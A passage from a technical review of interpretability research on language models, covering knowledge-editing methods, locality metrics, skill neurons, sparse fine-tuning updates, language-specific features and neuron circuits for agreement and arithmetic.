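| CounterFact | 1,000 | 0.99 / 0.76 / 0.32 | 0.99 / 0.65 / 0.50 |
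| CounterFact | 2,000 | 0.22 / 0.13 / 0.04 | 0.98 / 0.67 / 0.38 |

The edited models' general ability showed a similar pattern. After 3,000 ZsRE edits, the model edited with NMKE scored 0.64 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while the one edited with AlphaEdit scored 0. NMKE's score had dropped to 0.40 by 5,000 edits, so it slows the decline but does not stop it. On GPT2-XL and Qwen2.5-7B, where AlphaEdit did not collapse within 2,000 edits, NMKE led by only a few points.

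The paper's ablations lack a control with a random mask of the same size, which would show whether the choice of neurons matters. Its other comparisons suggest the choice may not matter much. General ability held up well after 2,000 edits whether the mask kept only general neurons, only specific ones, or both. When Liu, Sun and colleagues scaled every neuron's update by its score instead of leaving some neurons out, reliability after 2,000 edits fell from 0.94 to 0.72 and locality from 0.74 to 0.19.

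Masking also undermines the null-space guarantee. In the two-neuron example, the output for the preserved fact stays the same only because the two changes cancel. If a mask drops the second change, that output moves by (−1.25, 2.5). NMKE's better locality therefore can't come from a stricter null-space constraint. A simpler explanation is that NMKE changes the weights less. In layer 8, it left them about half as far from their original values as AlphaEdit did.

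### SCAN's features

*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) leaves the original weights unchanged. It uses a transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output with only a few active features. Each feature has a decoder vector, which has the same role as a neuron's value vector.

To find the features behind an answer, SCAN estimates the effect of each feature on each later one by multiplying its activation by a gradient. If A is the matrix of these direct effects, then A² contains the effects that pass through one intermediate feature, A³ those that pass through two, and so on. The total is

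A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For example, if feature A has a direct effect of 0.1 on feature B and an effect of 0.5 on feature C, which passes 0.4 of that effect on to B, then A's total effect on B is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

SCAN discards the weaker links and keeps the remaining features that are active at the last token of the subject. The number of features kept varies from fact to fact. It then trains new decoder vectors that produce the new answer. When a later prompt activates a similar set of features, SCAN adds the difference between the new and old decoder outputs to the running representation. SCAN measures similarity as the number of features the two sets share divided by the number that appear in either set.

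After 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SCAN scored 100% on reliability, 86.7% on generalisation and 95.1% on locality. AlphaEdit, which made its edits in batches of 100, scored 97.7%, 39.6% and 45.9%. SCAN also scored highest on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, and general ability remained stable through 3,000 edits. This stability is unsurprising because SCAN never changes the model's weights and is active only when a prompt resembles a stored edit.

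The position of the features mattered. For a question about the mother tongue of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes, SCAN found a feature that promotes "Spanish", "English" and "Arabic". The same feature was active for another Dutch speaker, so it represents languages in general. In Qwen3-8B, comparing all the features matched only 42% of rewordings to the right edit, while comparing only those at the last token of the subject matched 99%.

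These features may mainly identify the subject, though. CounterFact's locality prompts are about other subjects, so they can't show whether SCAN also makes the model give the new answer to a different question about the same subject. The main experiments compare features at different positions but don't test random features, so they don't show whether the edit has to use the features that produced the old answer.

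### Why repeated edits break a model

Published scores for AlphaEdit vary widely. In Liu, Sun and colleagues' test, its reliability on ZsRE was 0.32 after 2,000 edits. In June 2026, Suresh and Hariharan almost exactly reproduced the original result, reporting 94.5% for Llama-3-8B after the same number of edits. Batching probably explains much of the difference. Suresh and Hariharan made their edits in batches of 100, so they updated the weights 20 times, whereas Liu, Sun and colleagues updated them 2,000 times. When Liu, Sun and colleagues used batches of four, AlphaEdit's reliability after 2,000 steps was 0.68, compared with 0.90 for NMKE.

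Suresh and Hariharan also found that AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. They suspect that the architectures of the two models it failed on break its assumptions. In Gemma-2, for instance, a normalisation step rescales the feed-forward layer's output before it is added to the residual stream. This may partly explain SCAN's lead over AlphaEdit on Gemma-2.

Suresh and Hariharan found that after 5,000 CounterFact edits, the new answer was more probable than the old one in only 48% to 49% of cases in all four models they tested. GPT-J was back at 98% by 10,000 edits, which they could not explain. More worryingly, the edited models produced incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, even though the usual probability scores were still excellent. The released code may be at fault.

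Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, explain why edits accumulate into collapse. Methods such as MEMIT treat each edit as if it were the first, so each update can be equally large and the worst-case total grows in proportion to the number of edits, t. AlphaEdit and similar methods also protect earlier edits, which shrinks the update at step t to roughly 1/t of the first. The total is then at most about

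1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t ≈ log t

If the first update has size 1, the total size of the updates from 10,000 edits could reach 10,000 with the first approach but only about 10 with the second. These limits hold if each edit requires a change of bounded size, which stops being true when a model is close to collapse.

Editing all the facts at once avoids the build-up. Liu, Liu and colleagues derive a sequential update that gives the same result as a single joint edit:

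W = W₀ + BA⁻¹

Here W₀ is the original weight matrix. B is the sum, over every edit so far, of the required output change times the activations. A is the sum of the activations times themselves, over both the edits and the preserved facts. Both sums grow at about the same rate, so the total change stays bounded. The result is exact for a single layer, but can be approximate when editing one layer affects the next.

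With this update, MEMIT made 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B. On ZsRE, 90.9% of the new facts still worked, and accuracy on a general knowledge test was 70.5%, compared with 73.5% after the first thousand edits. The method selects no neurons, so good results after thousands of edits are not evidence that an editor has located the facts. Locality was still poor. On CounterFact, only 8.8% of unrelated answers stayed the same after 10,000 edits, compared with 11.3% after the first thousand.

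### What locality scores measure

Many locality tests compare the edited model's answers with the answers in a dataset, even if the original model would have answered differently. Liu, Xu and colleagues checked 2,000 such questions from ZsRE in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (January 2026). The unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the dataset's answer to only about 33% of them. An edit can't damage the model's knowledge of the other answers, because the model didn't have that knowledge before the edit.

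They also tested whether locality scores respond to damage. MEMIT has a setting that penalises changes to unrelated outputs, and they varied it by a factor of 10,000. On CounterFact, the standard locality score, which checks whether the model still prefers the old answer to the new one, fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%. But the edited model's top next token matched the original model's on 74.1% of prompts, down from 95.4%.

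The choice of locality measure can reverse a comparison between editors. On ZsRE, AlphaEdit has a better standard locality score than MEMIT (45.3% against 43.3%), but its top next token matches the original model's on only 32.6% of prompts, compared with 46.0% for MEMIT. This newer measure is imperfect, because a model can begin a sentence differently and still give the same answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues compared ten editors but did not include FiNE, NMKE or SCAN, so the locality of these three has not yet been tested with the stricter measure.

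An editor can also achieve high locality because its edits rarely take effect, so a high locality score means little unless generalisation is high too. In *ALOE*, Li, Xu and Xu (2026) built an editor with a learned gate for each fact that controls when the edit is applied. Locality was between 98% and 100%, but only 22% to 47% of rewordings produced the new answer. On a sample of CounterFact edits, the gates opened to an average of 0.86 for the original requests and 0.06 for rewordings.

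### Answers supplied during the test

Some tests also use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer and checks whether it predicts the next one. For example, the new answer might be "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" when the model would have started with "Illinois". The test marks the first word wrong but then supplies "Massachusetts", which makes "Institute of Technology" easy to predict. If each word were one token, the model would score 75% even though it would not have produced this answer on its own.

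*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared teacher forcing with ordinary generation, in which the model continues from its own earlier tokens. Every editor scored lower under ordinary generation, and the weaker editors' scores fell most. Teacher forcing therefore understates the difference between weak and strong editors.

Li and colleagues tested AlphaEdit more strictly by requiring the generated answer to match exactly. After 839 CounterFact edits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the new answer to 98% of the original questions and 81% of the rewordings. Only 33% of unrelated answers stayed the same, so AlphaEdit's locality looks poor on this model.

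### Facts that follow from an edit

If an edit makes Ann the sister of Beth, Beth's siblings should now include Ann. RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues (2024), tests for such ripple effects, and editing methods have generally performed poorly on it.

FiNE is no exception, although its dataset comes from the same researchers. On facts that follow logically from the edit, LLaMA-3 scored 21.7% before editing, 22.4% after FiNE and 21.2% after ROME. FiNE did better on questions that combine the new fact with another one, scoring 38.3%, compared with 22.8% for the unedited model and 34.5% for ROME. In two of the three models, the best results came from putting the new fact and worked examples in the prompt without changing the weights. In LLaMA-2, this method scored 70.2% on the logical test, compared with 28.8% for FiNE.

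Ye and colleagues argue that an edit request doesn't contain enough information to settle these cases. A request to make Smart a cello teacher fits the rule "change Smart's occupation", but it also fits "answer 'cello teacher' whenever Smart comes up". The details of the editing method determine which rule the model follows after the edit. Selecting neurons by their contribution to the old answer narrows the change, but it adds no information about what else should follow from the edit.

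Ye and colleagues also found that ripple effects need not come from the edit itself. When they applied older editing methods to recent chat models and asked questions in ordinary conversation, the models often combined the new fact with information they already held. More capable models did this better. A correct answer about a consequence may therefore show only that the model can retrieve the edited fact and reason from it.

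## Skills learned in fine-tuning

FiNE, NMKE and SCAN change a model deliberately, one fact at a time. Fine-tuning on a task, such as judging whether film reviews are positive, can change any weight, without anyone choosing which. The new skill could end up in a few neurons, in a few weights scattered over many neurons, or in tiny changes throughout the model. Researchers have reported all three, partly because they measured different things.

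### Neurons that predict a label

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) studied prompt tuning in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*. This method puts extra vectors, called soft prompts, in front of the text and trains them while leaving the model's own weights unchanged. The team used 127 soft prompts with RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT, on seven classification tasks covering sentiment, topic and the relation between two sentences.

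They then tested how well a single feed-forward neuron predicts a text's label:

1. Average the neuron's activation at one soft prompt over the training texts. This is its baseline.
2. For a new text, predict "positive" if the activation is above the baseline and "negative" otherwise.
3. Compute the accuracy. If it is below 50%, subtract it from 100%, because a neuron that is reliably wrong is just as informative.
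4. Take the best result among the 127 soft prompts, and average it over five separately trained sets of prompts.

Suppose a neuron's activation is above its baseline for 80 of 100 positive reviews and 10 of 100 negative ones. Predicting "positive" whenever the activation is above baseline correctly classifies 80 positive and 90 negative reviews out of 200, so the neuron's score is 85%. Wang and colleagues rank all neurons by this score and call the top ones skill neurons.

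On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the best neuron reached 91.6%, and the whole prompt-tuned model reached 91.8%. On tweets with three possible labels, a classifier using only the top neurons scored 56.0%, compared with 70.0% for the whole model.

A high score only shows that someone can read the label from the neuron. Attention may already have brought the model's prediction to that position. To test whether the neurons influence the model's predictions, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the activations, starting with the highest-ranked neurons. On every task, accuracy fell much faster than when they added noise to neurons in random order. Neurons ranked by an older measure of selectivity were no more important than random ones.

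Similar tasks had similar rankings, especially in the higher layers. Adding noise to the neurons found for film reviews also damaged sentiment classification of tweets more than adding noise to those found for other kinds of task. The neurons therefore seem specific to a type of task rather than to one dataset.

Wang and colleagues also ran an approximate sufficiency test, keeping only 2% of the neurons active in the top nine of RoBERTa's 12 layers and fixing the rest at their baselines. Accuracy on SST-2 was 89.3%, but on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 76.8% to 70.0%. It's hard to say how much the choice of neurons contributed, because they didn't report results for a random 2% and they left attention and the lowest three layers intact.

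The best neurons were informative even without training on the task. With random soft prompts, the top SST-2 neuron scored 78.1%, compared with 52.8% in a model with random weights. Pre-training must therefore have produced much of the ability, and prompt tuning made it easier to use.

Wang and colleagues argue that these neurons don't just respond to keywords, because the words most closely related to the top SST-2 neuron convey no sentiment. But the words at the bottom end of their lists include "sham", "bogus", "unnatural" and "abusers", which suggests the neuron may partly track negative vocabulary. Others have made the same kind of claim about "safety neurons". According to Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, intervening on about 5% of neurons reportedly restores 90% of safe behaviour.

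### Grafting a skill onto the original model

Ordinary fine-tuning does change the model's weights, so there the question becomes which changes matter. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, answered it by copying a few fine-tuned weights into the original model, which they call grafting. A mask γ holds a 1 for each weight to copy and a 0 for each weight to leave alone:

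grafted weights = γ × fine-tuned weights + (1 − γ) × original weights

For example, if fine-tuning changes four weights from (0.5, −0.2, 1.0, 0.3) to (0.6, −0.1, 1.4, 0.2), the mask (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, −0.2, 1.4, 0.3).

Gradient descent can't adjust a number that has to be either 0 or 1, so Panigrahi and colleagues let each entry of the mask take values in between. They start with a mask of the weights that fine-tuning changed most, then take 100 gradient steps to reduce the grafted model's error on the task. The fine-tuned values never change, so the graft tests what the model had already learned in ordinary fine-tuning.

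They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 13 tasks and limited each graft to 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500). With 4,096 training examples per class, the grafts kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task. That figure slightly overstates how much the grafts kept, because a model that only guesses also gets some answers right. The last column below corrects for guessing.

| Task | Fine-tuned | Grafted | Share of accuracy kept | Share of gain over guessing kept |
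|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.3% | 92.4% | 100% | 100% |
| AG News (four topics) | 92.7% | 91.1% | 98% | 98% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 88.0% | 84.7% | 96% | 91% |
| MNLI (three relations between sentences) | 81.8% | 78.0% | 95% | 92% |

These figures are still high for one weight in ten thousand. At this size, the weights that had changed most did much worse than the learned mask.

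The graft still relies on the original values of the other 99.99% of the weights. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the weights outside the mask to zero, even masks covering 90% of the model failed without retraining. A graft therefore locates the change that fine-tuning needed to make, and most of the skill may come from what the model could already do.

Fine-tuning also made the model overconfident, mainly through the changes outside the mask. On the tasks with two sentences, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 13.2 percentage points after fine-tuning but only 3.6 after grafting, which leaves out most of the changes.

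Whether a small graft exists depends on the training algorithm. The main experiments use plain gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. With AdamW, a more common algorithm, Panigrahi and colleagues found no small graft that worked well for a single task unless they penalized the total movement of the weights. AdamW scales each weight's steps according to its past gradients, so a weight with small gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients. This probably spreads the change over more of the model.

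### Several tasks in one model

Panigrahi and colleagues next trained one model on eight datasets together and learned a separate mask for each. The masks barely overlapped, although similar tasks shared somewhat more weights. To measure what a graft does for a task, they used

(grafted accuracy − original accuracy) / (multi-task accuracy − original accuracy)

If the original model scores 50%, the multi-task model 90% and the grafted model 80%, the graft has recovered three quarters of the gain.

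Each graft helped mainly its own task and a few related ones. Transfer could be one-way, as with two paraphrase datasets, where the graft for MRPC helped with QQP but not vice versa. Combining the masks of several tasks recovered around 70% of the gains for those tasks, and ten more gradient steps on the mask raised this to about 80%, with little effect on other tasks.

This result is better evidence of task-specific locations than the single-task grafts, because all the masks select from the same fine-tuned model and damage to one task can't explain a gain on another. The result also held with AdamW, which the researchers attribute to the pressure of learning many tasks together. But nearly disjoint masks don't rule out shared mechanisms, since every graft uses the same original weights.

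### Few weights, many neurons

A graft of 8,500 weights could be spread over as few as six of RoBERTa's feed-forward neurons or as many as 8,500, which is 23% of them. The model has 36,864 of these neurons, each with 768 input weights and 768 output weights.

The grafts were mostly in the middle layers and in three kinds of weight: the attention weights that determine what information a token passes on, the input weights of feed-forward neurons, and the layer normalisation weights, which rescale the running representation. A single layer normalisation weight can change the input to all 3,072 neurons in the next feed-forward layer, so a skill that occupies few weights can still alter the activations of thousands of neurons.

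### Reinforcement learning and the stored weights

The sparse but nearly full-rank changes that Mukherjee and colleagues found after reinforcement learning affected a similar share of the weights in nearly every matrix. Only layer normalisation stayed almost unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports a less even pattern, with most updates in the intermediate layers. Both patterns probably involve many neurons. A feed-forward neuron in an eight-billion-weight Llama model has over 12,000 weights, so if 5% of the model's weights changed and the changes were spread evenly, each neuron would have about 600 changed weights.

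Mukherjee and colleagues then restarted training from the original model and froze every weight that had not changed the first time. They tried this with DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and PRIME, which learns from answers that the model generates during training. Average scores were slightly higher than after full training, at 41.9 against 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME.

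The retrained models' weights also largely matched those of the fully trained models, at 94.0% for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Most of this match is automatic, because the frozen weights kept their original values during retraining and had barely moved during full training. If 23% of PRIME's weights were trainable, as the figures for the released model suggest, the other 77% would match without any training, and only about 59% of the trainable weights would match.

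The definition of "unchanged" is a bigger problem. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, the unchanged share fell from 80.8% to 52.5% in one model and from 96.0% to 71.8% in another.

The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Near 0.01, the gap is about 0.00006, so if training adds 0.00001 to a weight there, the result rounds back to the old value. Near 0.001, the gap is under 0.00001, so a weight can move to the next possible value and still count as unchanged under the fixed tolerance.

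Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical before and after training. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 19%. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but it changed more than half of the weights in several of the newer models.

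### Small changes that rounding hides

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their reinforcement learning with 32-bit weights. The models performed identically, but the weight changes were no longer sparse. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, found the same difference within one system, which trains a 30-billion-weight model in 32-bit numbers and sends a 16-bit copy to the machines that generate answers. In a typical update, more than 99.4% of the 32-bit weights changed, but only about 0.6% of the 16-bit ones did.

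Those figures are for single updates, but small changes can add up. If the 32-bit weight near 0.01 grows by 0.00001 four times, the total is more than half the gap between neighboring 16-bit values, so the 16-bit copy changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) distinguishes this from training purely in 16 bits, where each rounded-off change is permanently lost.

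Rounding also fits a result that Mukherjee and colleagues explain differently. They found that how many weights changed depended more on the type of training data than on whether the method was reinforcement learning. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. Training on text that is already likely under the model tends to require smaller updates, which are more likely to be lost to rounding.

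Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the changes look sparser, and they report that a higher learning rate removes most of the sparsity. They argue that rounding is not the whole explanation, because common training software accumulates updates in 32 bits. Their main evidence is that five training runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. In one block, about 58% of the weights changed in either of two runs were changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

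This overlap is real, but rounding may be a simpler explanation for it. Whether a change survives rounding depends on the size of the original weight, which is the same in all five runs, so small weights would visibly change more often even if every run updated all the weights about equally. The same objection applies to Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, against 37% by chance. In *Sparsity Curse*, the updates of two reinforcement-learning models at the same layer were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in unrelated directions, so two runs can change the same weights without learning the same thing there.

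### Choosing the weights before training

A fairer test of whether a few weights are enough would choose them without looking at which ones survived rounding. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, did this with the Fisher score, which measures how sensitive a model's own answers are to one weight. For weight i,

Fᵢ = average of (rate of change of log P(answer) with weight i)²

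where the average is over answers that the model itself generates. In reinforcement learning, they show that

|expected gradient for weight i| ≤ (spread of the rewards) × √Fᵢ

Here the spread is the standard deviation of the rewards for answers to the same question. If the spread is 0.5 and Fᵢ is 0.0001, the expected gradient is at most 0.5 × √0.0001 = 0.005. A weight with a low Fisher score therefore has a small expected gradient, whatever behaviour the rewards encourage.

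They suggest that many scores are low because a weight often affects all the likely next words in the same way. For example, after "She drank a cup of", a weight that promotes drinks in general would promote both "tea" and "coffee", so their relative probabilities would hardly change.

The researchers computed the scores for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, then trained only the top-scoring weights on maths problems. Training 0.1% of the weights achieved 85% of the improvement from full training, and training 5% achieved 99%. Random sets of the same size did much worse. So a small set of weights can be enough to learn the task, though the paper acknowledges that it may not be the only such set.

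Training randomly chosen weights worked better in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026), which used a related method where a model learns from a teacher model's judgements of its answers. The choice of weights made a small difference on one reasoning test. Peak accuracy was 35.5% with full training, 35.1% when training only the weights that full training had changed, and 32.9% when training a random set of the same size.

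### Neurons for one language

Multilingual models learn their languages mostly in pre-training, so language-specific neurons, like skill neurons, exist before any fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for them by measuring how often each neuron is active on text in each language. They scaled each neuron's frequencies to sum to 1 and computed their entropy, which is low when one language dominates. For example, a neuron active on 30% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in each of three other languages has an entropy of 0.40, compared with 1.39 if it were equally active in all four. They selected the neurons with the lowest entropy.

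Switching off one language's neurons harmed the model's predictions in that language much more than in others. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) cite this work as evidence that a small fraction of a model's units can strongly influence both its competence in a language and the language it writes in. These are different abilities, since a neuron that promotes Hindi characters could be essential for writing Hindi without helping the model understand a Hindi question.

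Saha and colleagues tried to make Hindi or Spanish the default language of Llama-3 8B. Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, they used sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in the activations that a separate network learns. Their "language neurons" are therefore not neurons in the usual sense. They scored each feature on two properties and multiplied the results:

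- how much more active it is on a Hindi sentence than on the same sentence in English
- how much increasing it raises the total probability of Hindi tokens, minus that of English tokens, over the first three tokens of the answer

Comparing translations of the same sentence is a good control, because a feature that responds only to the topic should be about equally active in both versions. After the researchers strengthened the chosen features and weakened those for English, the model did better in Hindi and Spanish on translation, question answering, inference and summarisation.

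The researchers selected these features because they push the model towards Hindi, so that effect is expected. The better task scores are more informative, but they may not mean that the model became better at Hindi. A model that used to answer Hindi questions in English would score higher just by answering in Hindi.

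## Small neuron circuits for agreement, arithmetic and two-step recall

Like Saha and colleagues, most researchers who trace fine-grained circuits have used sparse autoencoder features or similar learned units instead of single neurons. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of ordinary neurons were about as small and accurate as circuits of learned features, so learned features may not be necessary for some tasks. Their work and several studies of arithmetic provide the best evidence so far that a small group of neurons can control a behaviour.

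### Activations instead of outputs

The size of a circuit depends on what counts as one unit. Researchers comparing learned features with a model's own units usually took the numbers in a feed-forward layer's output as those units. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations that the layer multiplies by its value vectors to produce that output. In Llama 3.1 8B, this made circuits for subject-verb agreement about a hundred times smaller.

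They suggest this is because the activations form a privileged basis, a set of coordinates that the architecture treats differently from any other. The nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which encourages individual neurons to take on distinct roles during training. The output has no privileged basis, because rotating its coordinates and adjusting the weights that write and read them would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A neuron's value vector also typically affects all 4,096 numbers in the output, so one important neuron can look like thousands of slightly important outputs.

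### Relevance patching

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, too many to ablate one at a time on every prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single gradient computation:

estimated effect = (activation on an altered prompt − activation on the original prompt) × gradient

This approximation treats each neuron's effect as linear, so it is inaccurate where the model's response is nonlinear. The same approximation gave 0.31 instead of 0.61 for the toy Dublin neuron.

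Relevance patching (RelP) reduces this error by computing the gradient on a simplified version of the model:

1. Run the model normally and record every activation.
2. Work backwards from the answer to compute gradients, but treat some quantities as constants, fixed at their values from step 1. These are the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation steps, and the curved part of each neuron's nonlinear function.
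3. Halve the gradient wherever two varying quantities multiply each other, as the gate and the linear input do in a gated neuron.
4. Multiply each neuron's gradient by its activation, or by the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts.

Llama's nonlinear function is x × σ(x), where σ(x) is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the gate's input is 2, σ is 0.88 and the function gives 1.76. The ordinary gradient here is 1.09, and multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, which is more than the function's output. With σ fixed at 0.88, the gradient is 0.88 and the product is 1.76, which matches the output. If the linear input is 3, the neuron's activation is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. Without step 3, the gate and the linear input would each be credited with the full 5.28. Step 3 halves the gradient so that the two credits add up to 5.28.

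RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients took ten in these experiments. RelP's simplifications affect only which neurons it selects, because Arora and colleagues test those neurons on the original model.

### About 200 neurons for agreement

After "The secretaries near the cars", the next word should be "have", not "has". Arora and colleagues used four sentence templates like this one. For each template, they used 300 pairs of sentences to select neurons and 40 to test them. They measured the gap between the scores of the correct and wrong verbs.

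They then computed two numbers from this gap, replacing ablated neurons' activations with averages over a dataset:

faithfulness = (gap with only the circuit − gap with all neurons ablated) / (gap in the intact model − gap with all neurons ablated)

completeness = (gap without the circuit − gap with all neurons ablated) / (gap in the intact model − gap with all neurons ablated)

Suppose the gap is 5 in the intact model and 1 with all neurons ablated. If it is 4.8 with only the circuit intact and 1.2 with only the circuit ablated, faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95 and completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. Faithfulness measures whether the circuit is sufficient and completeness whether it is necessary, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0.

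With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons scored close to perfect on both measures, matching circuits of sparse autoencoder features. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits had needed to be somewhat larger than feature circuits. Activations also outperformed outputs in two Gemma-2 models.

Arora and colleagues count the same neuron separately at each token position, so their figure of 200 is out of more than two million combinations of neuron and position. In a larger circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries, neuron 12056 in layer 19 appears three times, at the subject, at the preposition and at the last word before the verb. It responds to plural subjects, among other things.

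The test also ablates only feed-forward neurons, so attention can still carry information from the subject to the verb. Replacing the neurons' activations with averages over similar sentences preserves whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between "has" and "have", but not why it produces a verb.

The connections between the neurons are less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach faithfulness above 80%.

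### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced the two-step question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model could first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it could rely on a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Using RelP on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely answers. This count excludes 12 neurons that scored highly on every dataset.

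They then picked 23 neurons whose automatically generated descriptions were relevant and sorted them into six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "Texas" group has only two neurons, 10965 in layer 6 and 3093 in layer 21.

The researchers steered a group of neurons by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model still answered with a state capital, but of a different state. This supports the two-step account, because if the neurons only promoted the word "Austin", we would have no particular reason to expect another state's capital in its place.

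Steering the six "state" neurons did not change the top answer, despite their high RelP scores. The labels are also imprecise, since one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston. Choosing the multiplier separately for each group makes steering more likely to succeed, and a negative multiplier reverses a neuron's effect instead of just removing it. Steering also doesn't test whether these 23 neurons would produce "Austin" without the other 234.

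Changing one "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the full set of 50 questions. This neuron seems to help determine whether the model names the state or its capital. It can't be where the model stores "Austin", because it has the same role for other states.

### An agreement circuit during training

Arora and colleagues studied fully trained models. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed subject-verb agreement through the training of eleven Pythia models, one with a billion weights and ten from separate training runs of a smaller model. Pythia's developers released copies of the models from many stages of training. The main test sentences resemble "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are".

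The larger model chose the correct verb in 99.0% of the sentence pairs by step 2,000 of 143,000, and in 94.8% at the end. Its circuit kept changing during that time. At first, two attention heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number to the verb position. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and neurons that had worked with one of the earlier heads gradually began working with the new one.

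Yao and colleagues also counted how many neurons at the subject position they needed to reach at least 50% necessity and 50% sufficiency. This number generally fell during training and then levelled off, but not smoothly. In the larger model it was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In two of the smaller models it jumped late in training, when the training loss also rose suddenly.

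The researchers assembled a circuit for the finished larger model from 18 neurons and the layer-13 head. Ten neurons are at the subject position, where they respond strongly to plural subjects. The other eight are at the verb position, and some make the correct verb less likely.

The tests differ slightly from those of Arora and colleagues. They use the gap between the log probabilities of the two verbs, which averages 3.48 in the intact model. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages reduces the gap to 0.76, so

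necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

For sufficiency, the researchers insert the circuit's activations from the matching sentence with the other number, such as "keys" instead of "key". If the circuit carried all the information about number, the gap would reverse to −3.48. It reaches −2.29, so

sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

After the ablation, the correct verb is still typically about twice as probable as the wrong one, down from about 32 times. The attention head accounts for most of the effect. Alone, it scores 67% for necessity and 68% for sufficiency, and adding the 18 neurons raises these scores by 11 and 15 percentage points.

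The circuit also worked on other sentences, scoring 73% on those with relative clauses and 82% on 80 examples from Wikipedia. It failed when the researchers added an adverb to the template. They chose its components partly by hand and did not try to capture every route. Another attention head and neurons at the preposition also carry information about grammatical number.

These results make it more plausible that BERT also has several plural neurons, which would explain why so few of its choices changed when Niu and colleagues suppressed one.

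### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found neurons for arithmetic that each follow a much simpler rule than a general procedure like adding digits and carrying. They studied four models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300.

A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the feed-forward layers in the second half of the model build up the answer. In layer 24, neuron 12439 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its value vector promotes the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a digit pattern, a remainder or two equal numbers. For 226 − 68, a neuron for results ending in 8 would narrow the range to 158, 168 and 178, and a neuron for results with 5 as the tens digit would favour 158. The neurons' contributions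 to each number's score add up, so no single neuron has to compute the exact answer.

The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. A match required 60% overlap between the prompts that fit the rule and an equal number of prompts on which the neuron was most active. This test is strict for a rule that covers a narrow range but weak for a rule such as "the first number is even", where chance would give about 50% overlap.

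An ablation provides better evidence that the rules matter. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. Accuracy on problems that did not fit the rule fell less on average.

The complete set of neurons is not very small, since high faithfulness required about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 for each of the four operations. The sets for two operations overlapped by 54% on average (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set). Within these layers, the researchers replaced the other neurons' activations with averages, but kept the important attention heads and the earlier feed-forward layers.

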